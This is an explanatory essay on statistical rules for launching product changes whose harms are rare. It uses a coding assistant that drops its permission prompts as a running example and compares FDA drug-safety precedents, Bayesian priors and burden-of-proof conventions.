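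The choice of rule also affects how large an experiment needs to be. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, calculate how many patients a trial needs to keep the largest regret below a chosen limit. With a yes-or-no outcome and a limit of one percentage point, the empirical success rule needs 145 patients per group, and a test at the 5% significance level needs 3,488. Tetenov (2017), in *Choosing sample size in randomized experiments*, explains that the test's largest regret is about five times as high for a given sample. Because regret falls with the square root of the sample size, the test needs about 25 times as many people.

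The 145 does not carry over to lost work, because a limit of one percentage point is five times the assistant's entire base rate.

*Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* (2019) applies the method to a melanoma trial that compared removing patients' lymph nodes with monitoring them by ultrasound. Removal can cause lymphedema, a chronic swelling. The paper combines survival and swelling into one score, in which swelling takes away a fifth of the value of surviving three years. The trial's planners had accepted a 17% chance of missing a five-percentage-point difference in survival, so the paper sets the limit on regret at 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. By this standard, 244 patients per group would have been enough, while the trial enrolled 971 and 968.

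These sample sizes give equal weight to a harmful adoption and a missed benefit. A company that weights harm more heavily needs a larger test to stay within the same limit.

### Thresholds that vary with the disease

The working paper *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) applies the cost rule to drug approval. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) published a later version in a journal. The working paper uses national data on the side effects of medical treatment to estimate the cost of approving an ineffective drug at 0.07 per patient, on a scale where death is 1. It uses the severity of the disease as the cost of rejecting an effective drug. It gives the drug a prior probability of one half of being effective and looks for the sample size and significance level with the lowest expected cost.

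| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

For pancreatic cancer, the break-even formula gives 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.07), or 91%, so the regulator should approve the drug unless the probability that it does not work is higher than that. For prostate cancer, the threshold is about 42%. The best significance level for the prostate cancer trial is 1.2%, stricter than the usual 2.5%, partly because the trial is larger.

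The figure for pancreatic cancer is probably too lenient. In the model, an effective drug has an effect of only an eighth of a standard deviation, yet the harm of rejecting it is set to the full severity of the disease. A drug that adds a few weeks of life removes only a small part of that harm. The ordering of the diseases is more convincing than the exact percentages. Similarly, in software, a fix for a fault that is already destroying users' work deserves a more lenient threshold than a change that saves a few clicks.

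### When another fortnight of data is worth the delay

The company can also keep testing. At a 44.5% probability of harm, withholding the change is better than launching it, but a further test might reverse that. Suppose the company runs the test for another two weeks with 10,000 new users in each group and then applies the 25% threshold to all the data. It would launch a harmless change about 56% of the time and a harmful one about 9% of the time. The expected gain is

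0.555 × 0.56 × B − 0.445 × 0.09 × 3B ≈ 0.19B

compared with zero for withholding the change permanently. The further test is worth running if it costs less than that. It would also expose some users to the possible harm, but with 10,000 people in the treatment group that means about ten extra cases of lost work, against 1,000 in every fortnight after a launch to a million users.

The choice between launching and testing further is closer when the first result is reassuring. If both groups had recorded 20 losses, the probability of harm would be 11%, and launching immediately would have an expected gain of 0.56B. Another fortnight of testing would raise this to about 0.67B, before accounting for the delay. If the change will be useful for a year, a fortnight's delay loses one twenty-sixth of the gain, or about 0.03B, and the company should continue testing. If a new version will replace it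 in 12 weeks, the delay loses about 0.11B, and the company should launch.

More data are also worth more when the decision affects more people. The formula in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* multiplies the benefit of choosing the better treatment by the number of patients still to be treated after the trial. Montazerhodjat and Lo also account for the harm of waiting for more data. If the drug works, each additional patient per group delays it for everyone, and they set the loss from this delay at 0.004% of the loss from rejecting the drug altogether.

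Further testing is useful only if a plausible result could change the decision. *Smaller clinical trials for decision making* re-examines a trial of a treatment that saved money and improved health. With fewer patients, the trial would have been more likely to miss statistical significance, but the economic case for adopting the treatment would hardly have changed.

### Withdrawing a launch

A company can usually withdraw a software change, which limits the loss from a harmful launch. Suppose that C is three times B when a harmful change stays in place for a year. If the company has an 80% chance of noticing the harm and withdrawing the change after four weeks, and the loss builds up evenly, C falls to

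(0.8 × 4/52 + 0.2) × 3B ≈ 0.78B

The threshold rises from 25% to 56%, and the company should launch the assistant even at a 44.5% probability of harm.

This depends on noticing the harm, which is difficult after a full launch because no control group remains. If the company keeps 10,000 people on the old version while a million use the new one, a one-sided 5% test would detect a 0.10-point rise about 72% of the time after two weeks.

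The threshold also depends on when the harm occurs. Users may lose most of their work in the first few weeks, before they learn which tasks are unsafe to leave to the assistant. If half of the year's loss falls in the first four weeks, the same monitoring reduces C only to 1.8B. The threshold is then about 36%, and the company should withhold the change. If all the harm happens at once, as when the assistant publishes a customer's passwords, withdrawing the change doesn't help the people affected, and the threshold stays at 25%.

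A partial launch is another possibility. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) shows that the best rule for minimizing average squared regret, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, gives the new treatment to only a fraction of people. The fraction rises with the strength of the evidence. This supports releasing an uncertain change to a share of users and keeping it at that share, instead of expanding the release on a fixed schedule.

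### Can anyone state the costs?

The obvious objection is that nobody knows B or C. A product team has no agreed way to measure the harm of a deleted folder, let alone weigh it against the benefit of a million saved clicks.

Every launch rule implies a ratio between the costs of the two mistakes, even if no one has stated it. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate the disease for which a standard drug trial, with a 2.5% significance level and 90% power, would be the best design. That disease would have about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02, far milder than any of the 25 diseases they examined. A company can likewise calculate the ratio its own rule implies and decide whether it accepts that ratio.

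The company also doesn't need an exact ratio. At a 44.5% probability of harm, launching is right only if C is less than about 1.25 times B. The team therefore only has to judge whether an extra 1,000 people per million losing their work every fortnight is at least a quarter worse than doing without the faster assistant. People can often answer a question like that even when they could not give an exact figure. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* uses this method with doctors, who imagine 100 similar patients and say how many they would tolerate treating unnecessarily. The melanoma reanalysis took its value for lymphedema from a study that had asked patients.

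The answer depends on whom the company asks. Users suffer most of the harm from lost work, while the company gets much of the benefit of a launch. If the company counts only refunds and support calls, C will be small and the threshold high.

A company may also want a stricter threshold than the costs of the two mistakes alone would justify, to deter teams from testing changes they know are harmful. Tetenov (2014) considers a regulator facing people who propose changes they privately know to be bad. They will pay for a trial if the expected value of approval exceeds the trial's cost, so to deter them the regulator has to keep the chance of approving a bad proposal below the ratio of the trial's cost to the value of approval. In software, that ratio can be very low because tests take little work. If a test takes a team two days of work and a launch is worth 100 days to it, the company would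 have to pass harmful changes less than 2% of the time. The argument applies only if teams can tell in advance that a change is harmful. They often can't, but a team that suspects a problem may still decide to run the test.

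## What do Bayesian launch rules do when data on harm are weak?

The break-even calculation started from a 30% probability of harm and allowed for only one size of harm. A full Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible size. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the data to get a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each size after the test.

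Stucchio (2015), in *Bayesian A/B Testing at VWO*, explains that VWO built its website-testing software on Bayesian methods because customers kept asking for the probability that one version was better than the other. None had ever asked for a p-value. A team with a worrying harm metric wants the same kind of probability, but when the data are weak, that probability depends heavily on the prior.

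### Four priors for one result

If the prior is a bell curve, the posterior is one too. Its mean is an average of the prior's mean and the test's estimate, each weighted by one over its variance. Under a flat prior, all sizes of harm are equally plausible, so the posterior mean equals the test's estimate. The table applies four priors to the coding assistant's result of 20 losses against 28, which gave an estimated rise of 0.08 points with a standard error of 0.069.

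| Prior for the rise in lost work | Posterior mean, in points | Probability of any harm | Probability of harm above 0.10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.080 | 88% | 39% |
| Centred on 0.05, standard deviation 0.10 | 0.070 | 89% | 30% |
| Centred on zero, standard deviation 0.10 | 0.054 | 83% | 21% |
| Centred on zero, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.027 | 75% | 4% |

If the company launches only if the probability of harm above the 0.10-point margin is below 5%, it would launch under the last prior but not under the other three. The last prior is equivalent to an earlier test with about 19,000 users per group that found no difference. The actual test had 10,000 per group, so the prior has almost twice as much weight as the data.

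A prior centred on zero pulls estimates towards "no effect". This guards against wishful thinking on a success metric, where shrinking a lucky estimate makes a launch harder, but on a harm metric it shrinks the estimated harm and makes a launch easier. If a change's true harm equals the margin, the 5% rule passes it about 5% of the time with a flat prior and almost half the time with the narrowest prior in the table.

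Stucchio calls priors completely subjective and says that people who start with different ones will eventually agree once they have evidence. Autotrader's *Moving to A(/B) Bayesian World* (2024) simulates this for click-through rates, and the posterior soon converges on the true rate despite a badly chosen prior. But clicks are much more common than lost work. For the data on lost work to have nine times the weight of the narrowest prior, the company would need about 170,000 users in each group. If it has to decide after a fortnight with 10,000 in each, it can't rely on eventual agreement.

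### Fitting a prior to past tests

A company with a long record of experiments can use them to estimate the prior rather than assume it, a method called *empirical Bayes*. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) reviews several ways to do this. The basic idea is that the estimates from past tests vary more than their standard errors can explain, and the excess is an estimate of how much the true effects vary.

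For rare harms, this excess is hard to measure. Suppose the true effects of past changes on lost work had a standard deviation of 0.05 points, and each test had 10,000 users per group and a standard error of about 0.063. With 20 past tests, the company's estimate of that standard deviation could fall between zero and about 0.08. With 200, it would usually fall between 0.035 and 0.061. The coding assistant's probability of exceeding the margin would be 0.4% at the lower value and 8% at the higher one, so even 200 tests might not show whether that probability is above or below 5%.

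Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, also find that a fitted prior becomes stable at about 200 past experiments, although error rates in their simulations were close to their best values with 50. In one simulation, they counted how often an experiment with ten metrics and no real effects produced at least one false positive. The rate was about 7% with the correct prior, about 10% when the past experiments came from two dissimilar programmes, and about 20% when the archive contained only experiments with significant gains. Adding more past experiments of the same kind didn't fix either problem.

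A prior for the coding assistant could easily have both faults. Most of the company's past tests would be of menus, colours and wording, which are very unlikely to delete a user's folder. Their effects on lost work would cluster around zero, so a prior fitted to them would pull the new result towards zero. But letting the assistant run commands without asking removes a check that may have been preventing losses. The relevant comparisons are earlier changes that removed such a check, and the company may have made only two or three.

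In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) chose experiments much more carefully when they fitted a prior to data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They used only changes to search ranking and the user interface, because engineers viewed those ideas as roughly equally promising. An average across promising and poor ideas would have described neither. They also warn against applying their results to newer products.

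They excluded tests that ran for less than a week because teams might have aborted them. Doing the same when building a prior for harm would be a mistake. Teams abort tests that are doing visible damage, so leaving those tests out would make serious harm look rarer than it is.

### The expected-loss rule

A rule based only on probabilities doesn't account for how bad each outcome would be. Stucchio objects to using the probability of error because it treats a tiny mistake and a huge one as equally bad. The 5% rule above similarly treats a rise of 0.11 points the same as a rise of 5 points.

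He proposes calculating the *expected loss* of each choice. For a launch, this is the average harm over the whole posterior, with zero for every case in which the change does no harm. If the posterior is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s,

expected harm = μ × Φ(μ/s) + s × φ(μ/s)

where Φ is the normal probability used earlier and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. For the coding assistant with a flat prior, this is

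0.08 × 0.876 + 0.069 × 0.205 ≈ 0.084 points

or about 840 extra people per million losing work in two weeks. With the narrowest prior, it is 0.033 points. The expected loss from keeping the old version, counting only lost work, is about 0.004 points with the flat prior, since the change probably doesn't prevent any losses.

The company chooses a tolerance, checks the results periodically, and stops the test when either version's expected loss falls below the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.10 points, both versions qualify after the coding-assistant test, and Stucchio's procedure lets the company pick either. The company would presumably launch the faster one, even though that version has a 39% probability of exceeding the margin under the flat prior.

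In a test of this size, the rule with that tolerance nearly matches Airbnb's impact check, which compares the estimate with the threshold. A change that truly raises lost work by 0.10 points would qualify for launch about 48% of the time. The rule also doesn't distinguish an imprecise result from a precise one with the same average. A test with two million users per group and an estimate of 0.084 points would have the same expected harm as the small test, but less than a 0.1% probability of exceeding the margin. That difference matters only if larger harms are disproportionately worse, as in the earlier example with squared costs.

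The tolerance also has to suit the metric. Stucchio says it should be so low that nobody would care about an error of that size, and his example for a test of button colours is 0.002. That is 0.20 percentage points, which equals the assistant's entire base rate of lost work. With 250 users in each group, no lost work in either, and a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, the expected loss is just below that tolerance. If the change doubled the rate of lost work, a test of this size would still record no lost work in either group more than a fifth of the time. At a tolerance of 0.01 percentage points, the company would need about 64,000 users per group before it could stop the test on equal counts of lost work.

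### Spotify's case against switching

In September 2026, Spotify published an article, based on Schultzberg and Frånberg's paper, on why it does not use Bayesian methods for its A/B tests. Schultzberg and Frånberg both work on Spotify's testing software, which is frequentist (built on error rates instead of priors), so the company has an interest in the conclusion. Most of the argument is mathematics and simulation that anyone can check.

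The article first criticizes the many platforms that present a flat prior with a probability threshold as an alternative to significance testing. Under a flat prior, the probability that a change does harm is one minus the one-sided p-value, so the coding assistant's 88% is one minus the earlier p-value of 0.12. A team that flags a guardrail only when the probability of harm exceeds 95% is running an inferiority test, while one that requires a 95% probability that the harm is below the margin is running a non-inferiority test. A team using Bayesian software still has to choose between the two.

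A Bayesian rule does not make repeated checking harmless either. In Schultzberg and Frånberg's simulation, a program checked a change with no effect up to 100 times and stopped as soon as the probability of improvement passed 95%. It declared an improvement in 30% of runs, the same rate as with repeated significance tests. By the same arithmetic, if a change's harm equals the margin, a team that checks the guardrail up to 100 times and stops at the first pass would launch the change about 30% of the time, instead of 5% with a single check.

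When a change had no effect, expected-loss stopping launched it in 50% of runs. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows around zero, and the expected loss of both versions falls below any tolerance. The rule then picks whichever version is ahead, which is the new one half the time.

Stucchio's rule was not designed to limit false positives, and Schultzberg and Frånberg acknowledge that it is the best of the rules they compared if launching a useless change has no downside. They then add a fixed penalty for each launch to represent burdens such as maintaining extra code. Once this penalty exceeds about 2% of the size of a typical real effect, a rule that requires some evidence of improvement does better. This criticism applies mainly to success metrics, because launching a change with no effect is the right decision when judged on a guardrail alone.

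Spotify is more favourable to the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the data under a range of possible effects divided by their probability under no effect. A team can check this ratio as often as it likes and still limit false positives. Schultzberg and Frånberg also note that data more than three times as probable under no effect count as positive evidence of no effect, which a non-significant result does not.

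This is risky for harm metrics because the factor depends on the range of effects in the comparison. If the possible effects on lost work have a standard deviation of 0.05 points, the 20 and 28 losses give a Bayes factor of almost exactly 1, which is no evidence either way. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the same data favour no effect by 3.8 to 1. The wider range includes many large effects that would have produced a bigger difference, so the data are less probable under it than under no effect. A team could report this as positive evidence of no harm, although a rise of 0.10 points fits the data better than no rise does.

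### What the Bayesian side can say in reply

Schultzberg and Frånberg's own results are a good argument for priors. In a simulated comparison, the correct prior cut the average squared error of the estimated effects to less than half that of the best frequentist method. Even a rough prior centred on zero did almost as well. But the prior from two pooled programmes increased the error by more than three quarters.

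Another argument for Bayesian testing is that people understand the output. *Straightforward Bayesian A/B testing with Dirichlet posteriors* (2025) reports that Autotrader switched partly to improve discussion of its results, and found colleagues' questions easier to answer afterwards. Spotify agrees that a probability is more natural than a confidence level. But it has not seen product decisions get worse because someone read a confidence interval as a probability statement, and it thinks a second system would confuse teams that share results.

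For harm metrics, Autotrader has the stronger argument. The important mistake with these metrics is reading "not significant" as "safe", and that mistake is hard to make when the launch document gives a 39% probability that the harm exceeds the margin. The company can get this benefit with a flat prior and no new data. It should also show the probability under other plausible priors, because readers can't tell from a single percentage how much of it came from the prior.

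### Heavy tails on the side of harm

A bell-shaped prior treats very large effects as practically impossible. In the Bing data, they were rare but far more common than a bell curve predicts. Azevedo and colleagues' 2018 paper covers about 1,500 experiments averaging 19 million users each. The main metric was the share of searches that succeed. The middle half of the estimated effects on it spanned only 0.036 percentage points, but the largest was a gain of 1.5%. On another measure of user experience, the largest change was a 13% fall, more than 20 standard deviations from the average.

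Most product changes do very little, but a few have large effects, so statisticians call the distribution of effects *heavy-tailed*. In their 2019 overview, Azevedo and colleagues show that the analyst should therefore shrink a small estimated effect strongly towards zero, because it is probably luck. A very large estimate needs little shrinkage because it is more likely to be a real outlier. A bell-shaped prior would shrink both by the same proportion.

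The distribution of changes' effects on the rate of lost work can have a long tail only on the side of harm. The base rate is 0.20%, so a change can lower it by at most 0.20 percentage points but can raise it by many times that. Suppose 19 changes in 20 follow the narrowest prior from the first table, and one in 20 raises the rate by anything up to one percentage point. The next table compares this mixed prior with the narrow one alone.

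| Losses (control, treatment) | Prior | Posterior mean, in points | Probability of harm above 0.10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 28 | narrow | 0.03 | 4% |
| 20, 28 | narrow with a harmful tail | 0.03 | 4% |
| 20, 50 | narrow | 0.08 | 31% |
| 20, 50 | narrow with a harmful tail | 0.21 | 72% |

With 28 losses, the prior's tail makes almost no difference. With 50, the narrow prior shrinks an observed rise of 0.30 points to 0.08, which puts the harm probably within the margin even though two and a half times as many people lost work. A company that uses a bell-shaped prior for harm would therefore discount large observed harms, the results it most needs to act on.

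The 2018 paper recommends running more and smaller tests when the distribution of effects has heavy tails, because even a small test can detect an outlier. This works for some harms. If a change raised the share of users who lose work by one percentage point, a test with 1,000 users per group would produce about 12 losses in the treatment group and 2 in the control group. But the model leaves out effects on users during the tests, on the grounds that effects after launch are much larger. That is reasonable for a search page, but less so when an outlier means that users in the test permanently lose their work.

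Small tests also miss harm when losses are no more frequent but one of them is enormous. A metric that counts affected users gives a deleted hospital database the same weight as a deleted folder. Measuring the amount of work lost would capture the difference, but a few extreme values would make the average very noisy. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Applications to Heavy-Tailed Response Data* (Tripuraneni, Madeka and colleagues, 2021), which discusses experiments in Amazon's supply chain, argues that such data need aggressive truncation or downweighting to control the variance. On a harm metric, that would shrink or remove the cases the company most wants to prevent, so someone should read those cases individually first.

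## Who has to prove what, and how does that decide the outcome of small tests?

A test may be too small to settle whether a change does harm, whichever statistics the company uses, but users still have to get one version or the other. A burden-of-proof convention is the rule for choosing between the versions when the evidence is inconclusive.

Under the *inferiority rule*, the company launches unless the data show significant harm. Under the *non-inferiority rule*, it launches only if the data rule out harm as large as the margin. An inconclusive result therefore leads to a launch under the first rule but not the second. The table gives the chance of a launch for the coding assistant with one-sided 5% tests and a margin of 0.10 percentage points. "Harmful" means the change raises the rate of lost work by exactly 0.10 points.

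| Change and rule | 1,000 users per group | 10,000 per group | 100,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, inferiority rule | 88% | 59% | 0.2% |
| Harmful, non-inferiority rule | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Harmless, inferiority rule | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Harmless, non-inferiority rule | 13% | 48% | nearly 100% |

With 1,000 users per group, only two or three people in each group would lose work, so the normal approximation behind the table is crude. In an exact count of the possible outcomes, the figures for the inferiority rule barely change, but the usual formula for the non-inferiority test would pass about 18% of harmless changes and 7.5% of harmful ones.

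The formula also passes a change whenever nobody in either group loses work, because the estimated standard error is then zero and so is the upper bound. With 100 users per group, this would happen about 60% of the time even for the harmful change. A company that uses the non-inferiority rule on rare harms therefore needs a statistical method designed for small counts, which would not pass the change on such a result.

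The convention matters most when data are scarce. Suppose the company tests 100 changes, of which 30 are harmful and 70 harmless. With 1,000 users per group, it launches about 93 changes under the inferiority rule, including 27 harmful ones, and about 10 under the non-inferiority rule, including one or two harmful ones. With 100,000 users per group, it launches about 67 under the inferiority rule and 71 under the non-inferiority rule. The non-inferiority rule is then slightly more lenient because it doesn't hold back harmless changes over a false alarm.

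### What each rule rewards

Under the inferiority rule, a small test helps a team that wants to launch. If its change does 0.10 points of harm, cutting the test from 100,000 users per group to 1,000 raises the chance of a launch from 0.2% to 88%. The effect is the same whether the team kept the test small to hide harm or because it was in a hurry.

Like a small sample, a noisy metric makes a harmful change more likely to launch under the inferiority rule. Suppose the company counts all lost work, including losses from crashed disks, and these add 0.80 points to the rate in both groups. With 10,000 users per group, the harmful change launches 83% of the time instead of 59%. Under the non-inferiority rule, the same noise cuts a harmless change's chance of launching from 48% to 18%, so the team has a reason to clean up the metric and run a larger test.

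But a team that knows its change is harmful prefers a small test under either rule. If the change raises lost work by 0.20 points, it passes the non-inferiority test about 2% of the time with 1,000 users per group and about 0.2% with 10,000. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) points out that a drug company seeking approval for a drug it knows doesn't work would choose cheap, small trials for the same reason. The team can also repeat the test, and a change whose harm equals the margin has a better than even chance of passing at least one of 14 independent tests. The non-inferiority rule therefore works properly only if the company also sets a minimum test size and counts earlier attempts.

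To deter such teams, the approver has to keep the significance level at or below the cost of a test divided by the value of approval. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) puts this ratio at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually comes last before a drug is approved. For the average drug, the conventional 2.5% level is therefore much stricter than it needs to be to deter them.

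A test that approves 5% of ineffective drugs may not be strict enough for a very profitable drug. In an example from Bates and colleagues, a trial costs $10 million and approves 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average, even though the test's error rates are unchanged, so it has a reason to run the trial. If 20 ineffective drugs were then tested for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

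The same arithmetic applies to the two launch rules. Suppose a team knows that a change does 0.10 points of harm, and the test has 1,000 users per group. Under the inferiority rule, the team gains on average from proposing the change if the launch is worth more than about 1.1 times the cost of the test. Under the non-inferiority rule, the launch has to be worth more than 20 times that cost.

Bates and colleagues also prove that an approver who doesn't know how many proposals are bad gets the best worst-case result only by making bad proposals unprofitable to submit. If bad proposals are profitable and nearly all proposals are bad, the approver loses more from false approvals than it gains from true ones. The worst outcome when they are unprofitable is that nobody applies.

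This proof assumes that proposers know the quality of what they propose. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), proposers have only private beliefs about it, which is closer to the position of most product teams. The approver's threshold still affects who takes part and what they report. Hossain and colleagues checked their model against public data on drug approvals.

Bates and colleagues include software engineers with ineffective features among the proposers their model describes. The model fits them imperfectly because a product team spends so little to run an A/B test. A minimum test size would help here too if the company has a limited number of users to test on, because each attempt would take at least a set number of them away from other tests.

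### A reversed burden for diabetes drugs

Rosiglitazone (Avandia) lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. Several early trials recorded more cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, on rosiglitazone than on placebo, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this family of drugs (Lebovitz, 2019). In 2007, Nissen and Wolski pooled 42 trials and found 43% higher odds of a heart attack, with a 95% interval from 3% to 98%.

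That July, an FDA advisory committee voted 20 to 3 that the drug raised cardiovascular risk, and 22 to 1 that its balance of benefit and risk justified keeping it on the market. The votes are consistent because the first was about the evidence of harm and the second was about whether to keep selling the drug.

In December 2008, the agency changed the burden of proof for every new drug of this type. BioCentury's *Diabetes safety test* (2008) describes the new standard as a middle path between safety advocates, who wanted large cardiovascular trials before approval, and people who would approve any drug that controlled glucose unless it showed signs of harm. The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) sets two limits on the risk ratio, which is the rate of cardiovascular events on the new drug divided by the rate in the control group:

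- Before applying for approval, the company should show that the upper end of the 95% interval is below 1.8.
- If the upper end is between 1.3 and 1.8, the agency can approve the drug, but the company must generally run another trial after approval to bring it below 1.3.
- If it is already below 1.3, the company generally doesn't need another trial.

These are non-inferiority tests with relative margins of 80% and 30%. The tighter margin requires far more data. If the drug has no effect on risk and the groups are equal in size, the usual approximation gives about 90 events for an 80% chance of ruling out a risk ratio of 1.8, and about 460 events for a ratio of 1.3. At an event rate of 2% a year, 460 events would take about 23,000 patient-years, or about 7,700 people followed for three years.

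The guidance also makes it harder for a company to pass by choosing a convenient test. It recommends including patients at higher cardiovascular risk and running trials for perhaps two years instead of the typical three to six months. An independent committee that does not know which treatment each patient received should classify the events. The agency adds that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper limit were below 1.8.

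### What the trials found

*Cardiovascular outcomes trials in type 2 diabetes* counts nine completed trials since the guidance, with 13 under way and four terminated. All nine met the non-inferiority standard, and four also found a significant reduction in cardiovascular events. *SGLT2 inhibitors in T2D and associated comorbidities* calls this reduction unexpected and says it first appeared in a trial of the drug empagliflozin. A small trial that only failed to find harm would probably have missed the benefit too.

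In diaTribe's *A Complicated Case of the Heart*, a patient who addressed an FDA panel puts the combined cost of two of the trials at $300 million and argues that money spent on trials without a clear benefit to patients is wasted.

The absence of failures could mean that the rule was unnecessary, or that it led companies to drop drugs they suspected were harmful before paying for a large trial. The completed trials can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include the abandoned drugs.

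In 2018, the agency asked its advisers whether companies should have to rule out an unacceptable cardiovascular risk for every new diabetes drug, even without a warning sign. The committee voted 10 to 9 in favour, but members on both sides wanted to adjust the rule, according to AJMC's *Narrow vote calls for keeping drug safety trials but many see changes*.

The FDA's draft *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdraws the 2008 guidance and notes that none of the trials had found an increased risk of ischemic events, those caused by blocked blood flow. It replaces the limit on the risk ratio with a minimum amount of experience with each drug. Companies should have at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure in Phase 3 trials, including 1,500 patients treated for at least a year and 500 for at least two. They should also include at least 600 patients with established cardiovascular disease. If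 a particular concern arises, the agency may still ask for enough events to rule out a meaningful risk.

The draft's minimum amount of data prevents companies from passing with a tiny test, but it doesn't guarantee an informative result. If 2% of patients a year had an event and the control group had the same 4,000 patient-years, the trials would record about 160 events. With that many events, trials of a harmless drug would rule out a risk ratio of 1.8 about 96% of the time, but a ratio of 1.3 only about 38% of the time.

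### What happened to rosiglitazone

The FDA (2015) says it lifted its restrictions on prescribing rosiglitazone in 2013 because the data "did not demonstrate an increased risk of heart attack" compared with two older drugs. It ended the remaining safety programme in 2015. Lebovitz thinks regulators had greatly exaggerated the problem.

*Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020) reaches a less reassuring conclusion. It uses individual records for 21,156 patients from 33 trials, then adds trials for which only summaries were available. The next table shows its heart attack results and the 2007 result judged by each of the different standards.

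| Data on heart attacks | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Significant harm? | Rules out 1.8? | Rules out 1.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 trials, 2007 | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) | yes | no | no |
| Trials with patient records, 2020 | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) | no | yes | no |
| With summary-only trials added, 2020 | 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35) | no | yes | no |

(The comparison is only an illustration, because the 2008 limits applied to a combined count of cardiovascular events during a new drug's development. For events as rare as these, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio.)

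The 2020 data did not show a significant increase in heart attacks with rosiglitazone, but they did not rule out a 30% increase either. Whether the drug passes therefore depends on who has to prove what, because it passes a rule that rejects drugs only for significant harm and fails one that requires ruling out a 30% increase.

The patient records give clearer evidence of a different harm, heart failure. The odds of it were 54% higher on rosiglitazone, with an interval from 14% to 109%. Under the 2008 guidance, companies should count cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes. Other events are optional, and heart failure is not named. Because the reversed burden of proof covers only the harms on the list, a company could have met both limits while its drug caused more heart failure.

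### The precautionary argument and its critics

The precautionary argument is that uncertainty about a change should count against the people who propose it. They choose the size of the test and gain from the launch, while users suffer any harm and usually have no say. The old version also has a longer record. If a million people have used the coding assistant with its permission prompts for a year, the company knows a lot about what can go wrong, including rare disasters that a two-week test would miss.

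Spotify gives a short version of this argument on its page about inferiority tests. It considers a missed regression worse than a false alarm, because the regression reaches users while the false alarm takes up some of a team's time. But Spotify also advises teams to start with inferiority tests, and following that advice makes missed regressions more likely when a test is too small.

Critics reply that withholding a change can also hurt people. The existing assistant causes 2,000 people per million to lose work every two weeks. Suppose a new version would lower that to 1,500. With 10,000 users per group, the new version would still fail the non-inferiority rule about 19% of the time, and with 1,000 per group about 80% of the time. Such a false alarm wastes the team's time, and it also means that 500 more people per million lose work every two weeks until the company runs a better test. With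 diabetes drugs, the equivalent harm is that patients wait for a better treatment, or never get it because no company thought the trials worth paying for. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients.

The existing product is also partly an accident of history. According to slides from cemmap, an econometrics research centre in London, people use hypothesis tests for choices they have framed as an innovation against the status quo. That framing can decide the result. Imagine a second company whose assistant has always run commands without asking, and which tests adding a permission prompt to reduce lost work. It records 28 losses in the control group and 20 with the prompt, the same data as the first company's in reverse. The improvement isn't significant, so the second company doesn't add the prompt, while the first company, using the non-inferiority rule, keeps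 its prompt. The two sets of users face identical risks but get different products because of what their company happened to build first.

This is a good objection to treating the old version as safe by definition, but it doesn't justify the inferiority rule, which makes it easier to launch a product the less data a company collects. The objection is stronger for drugs than for the coding assistant. A diabetic patient who waits for a drug may suffer permanent damage, while a programmer who waits for the faster assistant keeps clicking "yes" for a few more weeks. If the new assistant might prevent losses, the company should run a test large enough to find out.

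### Positions in between

A company can copy the two stages of the 2008 guidance. It could decide in advance to release a change to a tenth of its users if the upper bound on the harm is below 0.20 points, and to everyone once the bound is below 0.10. The coding assistant's bound of 0.19 would just qualify it for the partial release. Its estimate of 0.08 is close to the final margin, so someone should watch it carefully, as the FDA advised for a drug with an estimate of 1.5. After a partial release, the team has much more reason to finish the larger test than a drug company has after approval, because the team still wants to reach the other nine tenths of users. The drug company already sells to everyone, which is presumably why the FDA made the later trial compulsory.

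Another approach, closer to the 2020 draft, is to require proof of safety only when there is a reason for concern. This saves effort on changes to colours and wording. It fails if only a bad result in an earlier test counts as a reason, since small tests rarely produce one. The company should also consider what the change does. For example, removing a step at which users can stop a dangerous command is a reason for concern before anyone has collected data.

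Harshman proposes a rule for claims, not decisions. He would require anyone who concludes "no difference" to support that conclusion at the same 5% level as a claim that there is a difference. For a harm metric, this means passing a non-inferiority test. He accepts that this requires larger samples. Under his rule, the coding-assistant team could not write "safe" in its launch document, but the company could still launch and say it was accepting an unresolved risk. The 2007 committee separated claims from decisions in a similar way.

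The company can also require stronger evidence when a harm is more severe or harder to undo, for example by lowering the significance level of the non-inferiority test. With a margin of 0.10 points and an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, it would need about 11,300 users per group at a 20% level, 24,700 at 5% and 40,100 at 1%. It might use the 20% level for lost work that users can restore with one click and the 1% level for work they can't recover. For losses too rare and too serious to test, it would keep the permission prompt.

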